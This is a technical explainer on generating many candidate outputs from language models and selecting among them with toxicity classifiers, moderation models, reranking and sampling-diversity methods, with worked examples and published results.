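F1@K gives a refusal a score of zero, the same as an answer with no supported claims. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that makes models decline when they are likely to be wrong. With this method, the average score of Qwen3-8B, an open model, fell from 65.6 to 30.2 on five benchmarks. Ranking only by F1@K always places a mostly false answer above "I don't know", so a system also needs a minimum precision below which it returns nothing.

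Sometimes a candidate is good apart from one or two doubtful details. Goren and colleagues make those details vaguer instead of deleting them. Their system gets a confidence score for each claim from the model, writes a series of less specific versions of the doubtful ones, and keeps the most specific version that passes a confidence threshold. The false claim "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1904" might become the true claim "Marie Curie moved to Paris as a young woman". Across different thresholds, this balanced errors against retained information better than deleting the claims did, improving their summary measure by up to 35.6%. But the confidence scores come from the generator, so a misconception that gets a high score will stay in the text.

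## Checking candidates for toxicity

Checking for toxicity usually doesn't require a search for evidence, because an insult or a threat can be identified from the text itself. The hard part is deciding what counts as toxic. Most of the research relies on *Perspective API*, an online classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that would probably make someone leave a discussion. This definition doesn't cover wrong medical advice or politely worded stereotypes, so filtering those out requires additional checks.

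### Training a classifier and reading its score

To build a toxicity classifier, developers collect comments, ask several people whether each one is toxic, and train a model to predict the answers. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained BERT, a small language model, on a public set of online comments. They used *soft labels*: the target for each comment is the share of raters who called it toxic. If three raters out of ten did so, the target is 0.3, and training minimises

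loss = −[0.3 × ln *p* + 0.7 × ln(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the classifier's output. The loss is smallest at *p* = 0.3, so the classifier learns how divided people are about a comment. A majority vote would have taught it that the comment is simply harmless. The finished classifier was right on 96.8% of held-out comments. Accuracy can be a flattering measure, however. If 3% of comments are toxic, a classifier that calls everything harmless is right 97% of the time.

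Perspective's score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) explain in *RealToxicityPrompts* that the scores are calibrated, so about 70% of comments that score 0.7 should be toxic. A mild but unmistakable insult can therefore score higher than a veiled threat. Calibration on comments also may not hold for a language model's output. Three of the researchers judged 100 web documents and 100 texts from GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents but only 80% of the GPT-2 texts.

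A classifier should read the prompt along with the candidate. Welbl and colleagues' instructions to raters give the example of "in nice houses", which is harmless by itself but not as the ending of a sentence that begins "Poor people don't deserve to live". The raters also had to avoid marking a harmless continuation as toxic just because its prompt was toxic.

### Setting the threshold

A filter rejects every candidate whose score reaches some threshold. If the scores are calibrated, the best threshold depends only on how bad the two kinds of mistake are:

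threshold = cost of rejecting a harmless candidate ÷ (that cost + cost of returning a toxic one)

If returning a toxic text is nine times as bad as rejecting a harmless one, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidates, 60 toxic and 940 harmless, and a calibrated classifier scores them all. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of toxic candidates that the filter accepts, and the *true acceptance rate* is the share of harmless candidates that it accepts.

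| Threshold | Toxic let through | Harmless rejected | False acceptance rate | True acceptance rate | Toxic share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 33 | 3 | 55% | 99.7% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 33% | 98.9% | 2.1% |
| 0.2 | 11 | 31 | 18% | 96.7% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 103 | 5% | 89.0% | 0.4% |

Each step down the table rejects more harmless texts for each toxic one it stops. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 stops 13 more toxic texts and rejects 7 more harmless ones. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.05 stops 8 more toxic texts but rejects 72 more harmless ones, or nine for each toxic text stopped. That last step is worth taking only if letting a toxic text through is at least nine times as bad as rejecting a harmless one.

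Welbl and colleagues advise a threshold of 0.7 to 0.9 for moderating people's comments with Perspective, but set their own output filter, which used the BERT classifier, at 0.01. A much lower threshold makes sense when there are several candidates, because a system that rejects a harmless one can often return another, whereas a deleted comment is lost. Thresholds do not transfer between classifiers, so a builder has to set them using labelled candidates from the actual generator.

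### What the worst of 25 continuations measures

Gehman and colleagues also supplied the standard test. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages and cut each in half, using the first half as a prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores them. The paper reports two measures:

expected maximum toxicity = average, over all prompts, of the highest score among the 25 continuations

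probability of toxicity = share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more

If the highest toxicity scores for three prompts are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.6 and the probability of toxicity is 2/3. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a probability of toxicity of 0.48.

That second figure could arise even if only 2.6% of GPT-2's continuations were toxic, assuming that every prompt carried the same risk and the continuations were independent, since 1 − 0.974^25 is about 0.48. With ten continuations per prompt, the number used in *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual version of the test, the same model would score only 0.23. Results with different numbers of continuations are therefore not comparable. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* also reports the average score of all continuations, which doesn't have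 this problem.

Both of Gehman and colleagues' measures describe the risk of using the generator without a filter. *GLaM* (2021), a Google paper on a large language model, found that even mild prompts were very likely to produce at least one toxic continuation in 25. It adds that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for many applications. But a system that draws 25 candidates and returns one shows the user only that one, so toxic candidates do no harm if the filter rejects them all.

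To judge the whole system, researchers have to score the text it returns. They can still use the same two measures by running the system 25 times per prompt, as Welbl and colleagues did. The 25 runs then represent repeated use, and the number of candidates the system generates for each returned text is a separate setting.

### Choosing among finished outputs

Gehman and colleagues tested ways to change how GPT-2 wrote, but did not test choosing among finished outputs. Banning a list of swearwords and slurs lowered the probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.43, presumably because text can be abusive without containing any word on the list. Further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 0.23. PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state at each token, lowered it to 0.17 but took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2.

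Welbl and colleagues added a filter to the comparison a year later. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model generated up to four samples, and a BERT classifier scored them for toxicity. The system returned the first sample that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none did. The researchers then evaluated the returned texts with Perspective, so they didn't rely on the same classifier for filtering and evaluation. The two classifiers may still share some errors, since both were trained on online comments.

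| Method | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Steering with PPLM | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Training only on low-toxicity text | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Output filter, up to four samples | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
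| PPLM and output filter | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Low-toxicity training and output filter | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The output filter did better than either of the other methods used alone. It also left the model unchanged, while the strictest version of low-toxicity training, shown in the table, discarded 78% of the training documents. That training lowered the model's accuracy at predicting a passage's last word from 50.1% to 34.9%. The filter still let something toxic through for 31% of toxic prompts, partly because it always returned a text, even when all four samples had failed.

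Human raters confirmed the improvement. At least three raters judged each of 300 continuations per method, and methods with lower average Perspective scores generally had lower human toxicity ratings too. The filter hardly changed fluency. On a scale from 0 to 1, comprehensibility stayed at 0.98 with the filter, grammar fell from 0.98 to 0.97, and consistency with the prompt rose from 0.92 to 0.93.

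After strong detoxification, however, the raters judged most of the texts that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The high-scoring texts included a beer review, a description of truffle oils and an advertisement for double bass lessons. Much of this happens because few toxic texts remain, while the evaluator still flags harmless ones by mistake. In the worked example above, a threshold of 0.5 flags 40 toxic texts and 10 harmless ones, so one flag in five is wrong. If a good filter removes all but three of the toxic texts, an evaluator might flag two of those and the same 10 harmless ones, and five flags in six would be wrong. Once automatic scores are very low, a further drop may only mean that the system produces fewer harmless texts of the kind the evaluator wrongly flags.

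Human ratings have limits too. Welbl and colleagues' raters agreed only moderately, and the instructions didn't make clear how to treat satire, neutral reports of war and crime, or quotations of abusive language. The work was also unpleasant, and 62% of the raters said it affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

Google built the approach into a chatbot. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters that generate replies and also score them. Before fine-tuning, the model drew 16 candidate replies and returned the one with the best score, based on its probability and length. The fine-tuned version works in three steps:

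1. It generates candidate replies.
2. It predicts whether each reply is safe and discards those below a threshold.
3. It ranks the rest by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting) and returns the top one.

Scoring takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply, and has to process only a few more tokens to predict a rating. The safety labels came from 8,000 conversations in which crowdworkers chatted normally, raised sensitive subjects or tried to provoke the model. A reply counted as safe if, for each safety objective, at least two of three other workers found no violation. The objectives cover harmful suggestions and unfair bias as well as toxicity.

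Crowdworkers rated the resulting replies as clearly safer than the original model's, but much less safe than replies written by people. Making the model larger without fine-tuning did little to improve safety. But Thoppilan and colleagues also trained the generator on 800,000 conversation turns selected with the same scoring, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from filtering candidates.

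The least favourable result for reranking comes from Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*. They had a 400-million-parameter chatbot reply to toxic Wikipedia comments. Without reranking or steering, a classifier rated 60.7% of its replies safe. Reranking the beam search candidates by safety raised this to 74.6%, while DIRECTOR, the paper's own steering method, reached 90.3%. For a three-billion-parameter version of the chatbot, the figures were 56.1%, 66.6% and 86.2%.

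The comparison should have favoured the reranker, because the same classifier did the reranking and the final evaluation, according to the paper's appendix. If the reranker used nothing but that classifier's score, each of its failures means that the classifier scored every candidate in the beam as unsafe, so a better reranker could not have helped with the same candidates. Human raters compared DIRECTOR only with the original chatbot and did not judge the reranker's replies. They found 107 of DIRECTOR's 150 replies safe, against 54 for the original.

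### Steering token by token

DIRECTOR gives the generator a second output layer, which estimates how likely each possible next token is to keep the reply safe. The system multiplies the token's ordinary probability by this estimate, raised to an adjustable power, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) estimates how likely a partly written text is to be non-toxic once finished. TRACE trains a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, to imitate the generator. A small classifier gives every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1, and the product of a text's weights is its estimated probability of being non-toxic. Both models are simple enough that TRACE can calculate the average of this product over all possible continuations without sampling any.

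Suppose the generator gives "idiot" a probability of 0.6 as the next word and "expert" 0.4, and the expected chance of a non-toxic text is 0.1 after "idiot" and 0.9 after "expert". Multiplying the two numbers for each word gives 0.06 and 0.36, so after rescaling "idiot" has a probability of 0.14 and "expert" 0.86.

On GPT-2 Large, TRACE lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.385 to 0.187 and the probability of toxicity from 0.254 to 0.026. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to another language model, rose slightly from 25.6 to 27.5, and variety of wording stayed almost the same. Generation took about 1.1 times as long as usual. Gains were similar on Gemma-2B, a newer Google model, where the probability of toxicity fell from 0.23 to 0.02. Direct preference optimisation, which retrains the generator, was about as effective on GPT-2 Large but made its texts noticeably less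 varied, which matters if a filter will later choose among them.

Weng and colleagues did not test best-of-N, so their results don't show whether TRACE beats a filter. Studies that compared filtering with steering on the same generator disagree. Welbl and colleagues' filter clearly beat PPLM. In Arora and colleagues' smaller chatbot, the reranker beat FUDGE, an older steering method (62.8%), and roughly matched PACER, which steers and then reranks (73.1%), but it lost to DIRECTOR. With the larger chatbot, PACER also beat the reranker. The outcome depends on how good the steering method is and on whether the generator produces any harmless candidates.

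To steer quickly, TRACE gives each token one weight regardless of context, so "kill" counts the same in a threat as in advice on killing a frozen computer program. A neural classifier fitted the toxicity scores far better, with a loss of 0.007 against 0.386 for TRACE's weights. A filter can use such a classifier because the classifier only has to run once on each finished text. If a builder has access to the token probabilities, it is sensible to use both steering and filtering, since PPLM with the filter did better than either alone in the table above.

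### Harmless text that filters reject

Toxicity classifiers make more mistakes on some people's language than on others'. Welbl and colleagues used the Perspective classifier to score tweets in African-American English and White-aligned English. It scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned ones. Differences in the tweets' content may explain part of this gap, but a second test suggests that the classifier contributes to it. When an unmodified language model continued tweets from both groups, the classifier's scores gave a probability of toxicity of 0.72 for African-American English and 0.59 for White-aligned English. Human raters found almost no difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10.

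Mentions of identity groups have a similar effect. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unmodified model's continuations but in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. For the model trained on low-toxicity text, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring continuations. One author read 50 of these texts as a rough check and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and the rest unclear. This happens partly because abusive comments in the training data mention such groups unusually often, so a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

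Drawing more candidates does little to help when a filter wrongly rejects most harmless texts about a particular subject. A filter that rejects 11% of harmless candidates at random will almost never reject four in a row. But if it rejects 90% of harmless texts about gay people, it will reject all four 66% of the time, and users who ask about that subject will mostly get no answer or an evasive one.

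The usual measures of language quality can miss the problem completely. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with at least probability ε, it can raise the model's loss per token on a text of *n* tokens by no more than

−ln(ε) ÷ *n*

If a filter rejected all but one in 100 million texts about female actors, the loss per token on a 500-token text would rise by at most 18.4 ÷ 500, or about 0.04, from an ordinary level of about 2.4. Someone checking only the average loss would therefore miss that the system almost never writes about actresses. A direct test is to collect harmless prompts in different dialects and about different groups, and compare how many candidates the filter accepts for each.

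Another problem with choosing the candidate with the lowest toxicity score is that the safest reply often says very little. Thoppilan and colleagues mention a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, more than for some large dialogue models. DIRECTOR also tended to answer abuse with stock apologies such as "I'm sorry. I didn't mean to hurt your feelings", which may be a good reply to an insult but a poor one to a question.

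LaMDA reduces this risk by filtering out unsafe replies first and then ranking the rest by quality. Suppose a user says "I love Eurovision" and two replies pass the safety filter. "Me too" has probabilities of 0.95 for sensible, 0.10 for specific and 0.05 for interesting, which gives a score of 3.00 because sensibleness is weighted three times as heavily as the others. A reply that names a favourite song has 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30, which gives 3.90, so it is chosen even if its toxicity score is slightly higher. The same order works when candidates must also pass a factual check.

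### How often current moderation models are wrong

Developers can download moderation models trained to detect many kinds of harmful output, including toxic language. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on 5,000 English and Chinese responses from four small models in *TRACE*, a benchmark unrelated to the steering method. F1 here combines precision, the share of flagged responses that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe responses that the moderation model flags.

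| Moderation model | Parameters | F1 on final responses |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 86.1 |
| PolyGuard | 8 billion | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 81.5 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 69.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 62.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 57.9 |

The choice of model matters much more than its size. If the best-scoring model had equal precision and recall, it would miss about 14% of the unsafe responses and reject about 11% of the safe ones, given that 45% of the responses were unsafe. The test is hard because many prompts disguise a harmful request and two of the four generators had been altered to rarely refuse. Three language models supplied most of the labels by majority vote, so a correct moderation model was marked wrong wherever the vote was mistaken.

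The moderation models were also very poor at identifying the words that justified a verdict. On final responses, the best one scored 13.7 out of 100 for overlap with the labelled evidence. A system therefore can't rely on them to cut out only the offending passage or to tell a user which words caused a rejection.

Rejections are less frequent in ordinary use. *PGuard* (2026) presents a moderation model that can check a response while the generator is still writing it. In harmless real-world text traffic, its versions blocked 2.3% to 2.8% of responses, similar to competing models, and 3.7% to 5.1% of user requests. On two collections of harmless messages that resemble dangerous ones, the version with the fewest mistakes on responses still blocked 4.2% of them.

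Many published error rates are for filtering requests, and they can't substitute for error rates on outputs. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), small versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions and ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model, scored 96.2% for refusing harmful questions with responses suited to the case. With Llama Guard in front of it, that score fell to 1.3% because the questions no longer reached the model. A filter that checks finished candidates instead can let such refusals through.

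## Producing a large and varied set of candidates

A filter can only select from what the generator produces, and a few near-identical outputs may all be unusable. Xu and colleagues therefore want the generator to produce thousands of different candidates.

Their algorithm therefore looks for as many texts as possible above some minimum probability, whereas beam search looks for the most probable text. Beam search is poorly suited to finding many texts because its outputs overlap heavily and it discards most of what it computes. With 16 beams on XSum, 71.3% of the steps it computed never became part of a finished summary, although many of the discarded texts were only slightly less probable than the ones it kept.

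### Best-first search

Beam search extends all its unfinished texts together, one token at a time. *Best-first search* keeps a list of unfinished texts of any length and always extends the most probable one. On its own, it often fails to finish any text, because each added token lowers a text's probability and the search keeps going back to shorter ones.

Xu and colleagues solve this with *depth-first completion*. Whenever the search takes a beginning from the list, it keeps adding the most probable next token until the text ends. Along the way, it also adds new beginnings to the list, each made of the text so far plus one of the other likely tokens (they considered the top five).

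A follow-up paper, *Best-k Search Algorithm for Neural Text Generation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), measured how badly the plain version does without this completion step. With the same budget as ten beams, it finished no summary for 3% of articles and took 13.7 seconds per article, compared with 0.7 for beam search. The paper's version extends the best five or ten beginnings at once, which makes it about ten times faster. It also lowers a beginning's score the longer it goes without being extended, so the search tends to finish the outputs it has started. Its outputs were more varied than those of beam search, at similar quality.

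### Merging texts into a lattice

Different beginnings often lead to the same continuations. Xu and colleagues merge two beginnings if their last few tokens match and their lengths are similar. This produces a *lattice*, a graph in which many texts share words and every route from start to end is a candidate.

Suppose a model summarises an article about a council vote. The summary starts with "The" (probability 0.6) or "Leeds" (0.3), and "council has" always follows. The next word is "rejected" (0.7) or "blocked" (0.25), followed by "the" and then "plan" (0.5) or "scheme" (0.4). The search merges partial summaries whose last two words match, such as "The council has" and "Leeds council has".

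1. The search takes the most probable word each time and writes "The council has rejected the plan". Three alternatives go on the list: "Leeds" (0.30), "The council has rejected the scheme" (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.168) and "The council has blocked" (0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15).
2. "Leeds" is now the most probable beginning. The search extends it to "Leeds council has", finds that the last two words match "The council has", and merges the two. Whatever can follow one can now follow the other, so the lattice holds two texts.
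3. The search takes "The council has rejected the scheme", which is already complete. Both first words lead to it, which makes four texts.
4. The search extends "The council has blocked" to "blocked the plan". The last two words match "rejected the plan", so it merges these as well.

The two versions of the algorithm differ in how much they merge. *RCB* joins only the final matching word, "plan". "Blocked" then leads to "plan" but not to "scheme", and the lattice holds 2 × 3 = 6 texts. *ZIP* works backwards through the matching words and also joins the two copies of "the", so either verb can lead to either noun:

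{The / Leeds} council has {rejected / blocked} the {plan / scheme}

That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 texts. Without merging, the same four steps would have produced four.

The savings depend on the assumption that the model would continue both merged beginnings in the same way, since it never computed a probability for "Leeds council has blocked the scheme". Xu and colleagues tested this on XSum by checking whether the model's next four tokens would be the same for both beginnings. When merging required a four-token match, they were the same for 71.2% of RCB's merges and 62.5% of ZIP's. Bad merges produce texts such as "GPs, nurses and nurses should".

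### What variety gains and what it costs

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on 100 XSum articles, giving each method about the same number of model calls. ROUGE-2 measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with the human-written one. Self-BLEU measures how much the candidates overlap, and a score of 100 means they are identical.

| Method | Texts per article | Self-BLEU | Best ROUGE-2 | Average ROUGE-2 | Grammar errors per token |
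|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 20 | 87 | 26.3 | 17.7 | 0.3% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.9 | 20 | 50 | 28.1 | 13.3 | 0.8% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.5 | 20 | 51 | 26.6 | 11.6 | 1.4% |
| Best-first search, no merging | 30 | 68 | 30.1 | 15.6 | 0.4% |
| Best-first search with RCB | 7,758 | 65 | 35.8 | 15.2 | 0.8% |
| Best-first search with ZIP | 95,744 | 53 | 36.8 | 13.2 | 1.4% |

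From beam search to ZIP, the best candidate improves by 10.5 points and the average one falls by 4.5. Variety therefore pays only with a good selector. Suppose a selector recovers a fixed share of the distance between the average candidate and the best one:

| Share recovered | Beam search | RCB | ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random pick) | 17.7 | 15.2 | 13.2 |
| 0.2 | 19.4 | 19.3 | 17.9 |
| 0.5 | 22.0 | 25.5 | 25.0 |
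| 0.8 | 24.6 | 31.7 | 32.1 |

A selector that recovers less than about a fifth of the distance does better with plain beam search, and ZIP overtakes RCB only when the selector recovers more than two thirds. In Eikema and Aziz's translation experiment, choosing by consensus recovered a little under half. The table also makes the large sets look better than they are, since a real selector probably recovers a smaller share when there are thousands of bad candidates it could choose by mistake.

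More variety does not always improve the best candidate. Sampling at temperature 1.5 produced far more varied summaries than beam search, but its best summary was hardly better. In French-to-English translation, ZIP's best candidate scored 56.8 BLEU and RCB's scored 64.6. Careless merging presumably does more damage here because a sentence has fewer good translations than an article has good summaries.

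Xu and colleagues proposed the lattice as a source of candidates for factuality and toxicity filters but did not test it with either. A high ROUGE-2 score shows that some candidate resembles the human summary, which is weak evidence that a filter would find a true one. Their error analysis also gives reason for caution, because the search branches most where the model is unsure of the next token. After "The company, founded in", it stored guesses such as 1989 and 1999 as separate candidates. In the council example, if the article is about Bradford, half of the texts in either lattice wrongly name Leeds.

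Checking 95,744 summaries one by one is also impractical for most systems, so a lattice needs a filter that can score each shared part only once.

### Variety of wording and variety of content

ZIP's 95,744 summaries use only 124 different words per article, while 20 samples at temperature 1.5 use 170. Most texts in the lattice rearrange the same phrases, which adds variety of wording but little variety of content. These three sentences show the difference:

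- A: "The council rejected the plan on Tuesday."
- B: "The council rejected the plan on Wednesday."
- C: "On Tuesday, councillors voted the proposal down."

A and B share six of their seven words but state different facts, while A and C state the same fact in different words. A factuality filter treats A and C alike, so having both hardly improves the chance of finding a true candidate. Having B as well as A helps more, because B could be true if A is false.

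Self-BLEU, the number of distinct words in the set, and *edit distance* (the number of changes needed to turn one text into another) all measure wording. They take little compute, but by any of them, A and B would count as near-copies.

Researchers often compare the content of outputs using an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The *cosine similarity* between two embeddings is 1 for identical texts. The *Vendi score* turns these similarities into an effective number of different outputs. A set of ten copies of one text scores 1, and a set of ten texts with nothing in common scores 10.

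Embeddings make answers to the same prompt look more alike than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared responses that answered one prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity between these responses was 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.11 for responses to unrelated prompts. Two candidates with a similarity of 0.7 have a Vendi score of about 1.5, even if their ideas have nothing in common. An embedding score is useful for comparing two methods on the same prompts but is not very informative by itself.

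Counting distinct answers is more direct. The benchmark *NoveltyBench* (2025) uses a small classifier that decides whether two outputs are equivalent. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its developers labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by hand and trained the classifier on 1,000 of them. A program compares each candidate with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. If ten candidates fall into groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1, there are four distinct answers. The effective number, which takes the group sizes into account, is 2.6:

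effective number = exp(−Σ share × ln share) = exp(−0.7 × ln 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 2.6

The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of held-out pairs. For factual text, a builder could instead group two candidates only if each entails the other, which would separate a candidate with "Tuesday" from an otherwise identical one with "Wednesday."

### Temperature and nucleus settings

Best-first search and lattices need the model's token probabilities and a custom decoder. Most builders work with models that offer fewer controls and whose outputs are very repetitive. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of these sets of 50, the average similarity between responses was above 0.8. In a simpler example from the slides for *SimpleStrat*, a prompting method, a model asked to play rock, paper,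 scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100.

For a single prompt, the variety added by a higher temperature helps only if it makes each draw more likely to be acceptable, as Jeong (2026) explains in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* If *p* is the probability that one draw is acceptable, then the coverage of N independent draws, meaning the probability that at least one is acceptable, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. The temperature that gives the highest *p* therefore also gives the highest coverage for every N.

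Yet builders who draw more samples usually do better with a higher temperature. For one version of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, the best setting was about 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for 100. This happens because one setting has to serve many prompts. In an example based on Jeong's, half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and a higher temperature hurts the easy ones but helps the hard ones:

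| Temperature | *p*, easy prompt | *p*, hard prompt | Average coverage, 1 draw | Average coverage, 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.972 |
| High | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.990 |

With ten draws, the easy prompts succeed at almost any temperature, so the result depends on the hard ones. If a higher temperature helped the easy prompts and hurt the hard ones, the best temperature would fall as the number of draws grew.

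A system could also draw its candidates at several temperatures. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) tested this on code, mathematics and reasoning questions with four open models, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 or more temperatures. For almost every question, the success rate had a single peak as the temperature varied. The best possible mixture of temperatures beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of candidates, but choosing a single temperature to suit the number of candidates achieved most of that gain.

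Splitting draws between two temperatures can work less well than using one compromise temperature for all of them. Suppose two questions have different best temperatures, each with a success rate of 5% per draw, and a compromise temperature gives 3% on both. Forty draws at the compromise solve either question with probability 1 − 0.97^40, or 70%. If the draws are split, only 20 are at the right temperature for each question, and the probability falls to 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. As a rule of thumb, splitting helps only if the best temperature more than doubles the compromise's success rate. Spreading draws evenly over a range of temperatures is still a reasonable default for a builder who can't tune the setting, since it never did much worse.

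None of these questions required factual prose. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) found that when models answer factual questions from memory, their accuracy falls steadily as the temperature rises. Some small models lost over 60% of their accuracy, while larger ones such as GPT-4o-mini lost much less. The effect is less clear when models answer from a source document. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models at temperatures from 0 to 1. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but at higher temperatures most models invented fewer answers and were less likely to get stuck in endless loops.

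A higher temperature can also make a filter that relies on agreement among candidates less reliable. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that fewer questions had answers that all meant the same thing. Hallucinations did not become consistently easier to detect, because some of the added variation was unrelated to hallucination.

Extreme sampling settings ruin the text. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed Vendi scores only over outputs with at least 95% of the model's usual quality. On story writing, GPT-OSS-120B scored 5.25 at temperature 1. At temperature 3, it scored 3.07 when sampling from the ten most probable tokens and 0.44 when sampling from the top twenty, because few of the stories were still good enough to count.

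Nucleus thresholds involve the same trade-off. In Xu and colleagues' XSum experiment, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered self-BLEU from 57 to 50, but the best summary's score fell from 30.2 to 28.1 and the average score from 14.5 to 13.3. *Min-p* sampling adjusts its cut-off to the model's confidence, and its inventors present it as a way to increase variety. Jiang and colleagues tried it at temperature 2, and 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the human ratings the inventors collected show no gain in variety over ordinary sampling.

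### Varying the prompt

Some commercial models do not let users change the temperature when the model reasons before it answers. Geng and colleagues encountered this restriction with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026. The builder can still change the prompt between draws.

Rewording the prompt changes the wording of the answers more reliably than their content. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, once plainly and once after telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the poet instruction, the embeddings spread in more directions, and a measure of this spread rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. However, the most common idea's share of the responses that a labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%.

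Other methods add something random to each prompt. Geng and colleagues tested giving the model a persona from a large collection, and giving it a meaningless string of characters to base its answer on. A system can also have the model reason in a different language each time. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that mixing languages gave more varied outputs than reasoning only in English, and often as much variety as the best single language.

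Geng and colleagues' own method, Gacha Decoding, leaves the random choices to an ordinary random number generator:

1. The model lists the decisions that will shape its answer, such as a story's setting and narrator.
2. For the first decision, it lists several options, and the program picks one at random.
3. It does the same for each later decision, taking the earlier choices into account.
4. It writes an answer that fits all the choices.

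On open-ended chat prompts, 256 answers from Claude Opus 4.8 with this method had 7.1 times the Vendi score of 256 ordinary samples. About 55 of the method's answers were as varied as 256 answers from list prompts, about 23 were as varied as 256 with personas, and about 7 were as varied as 256 with random strings. The random number generator is essential. When the model chose "at random" itself, the score fell from 10.61 to 5.34, because the model kept choosing options from the middle of its own list.

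The method suits tasks where every option is valid. For a biography, the decisions could be which part of the person's life to describe and in how much detail. If the model treated a birth year as a decision and listed five options, at least four would be wrong. Geng and colleagues measured quality with general ratings, so a developer would have to check separately whether the varied answers are true.

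### Asking for several answers at once

When a model writes several answers in one response, it can see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) also ask the model to state a probability for each answer. They request five responses, either from the full range or only unlikely ones, such as those with a probability below 0.10. Lowering that limit makes the answers more varied. The method works through any interface, and the builder can combine it with a higher temperature.

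On poems, stories and jokes, this increased embedding-based variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one answer at a time. Human raters compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

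For jokes, nearly all of the gain from verbalized sampling came from asking for a list, not from asking for probabilities. Geng and colleagues later found that plain lists often beat verbalized sampling, perhaps because they tuned the length of the lists and drew up to 512 answers per prompt, where earlier studies drew about 8 to 32. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) found that plain lists were more varied than separate draws, at comparable quality. A builder can start with a plain list and add probabilities only if they help on the actual prompts.

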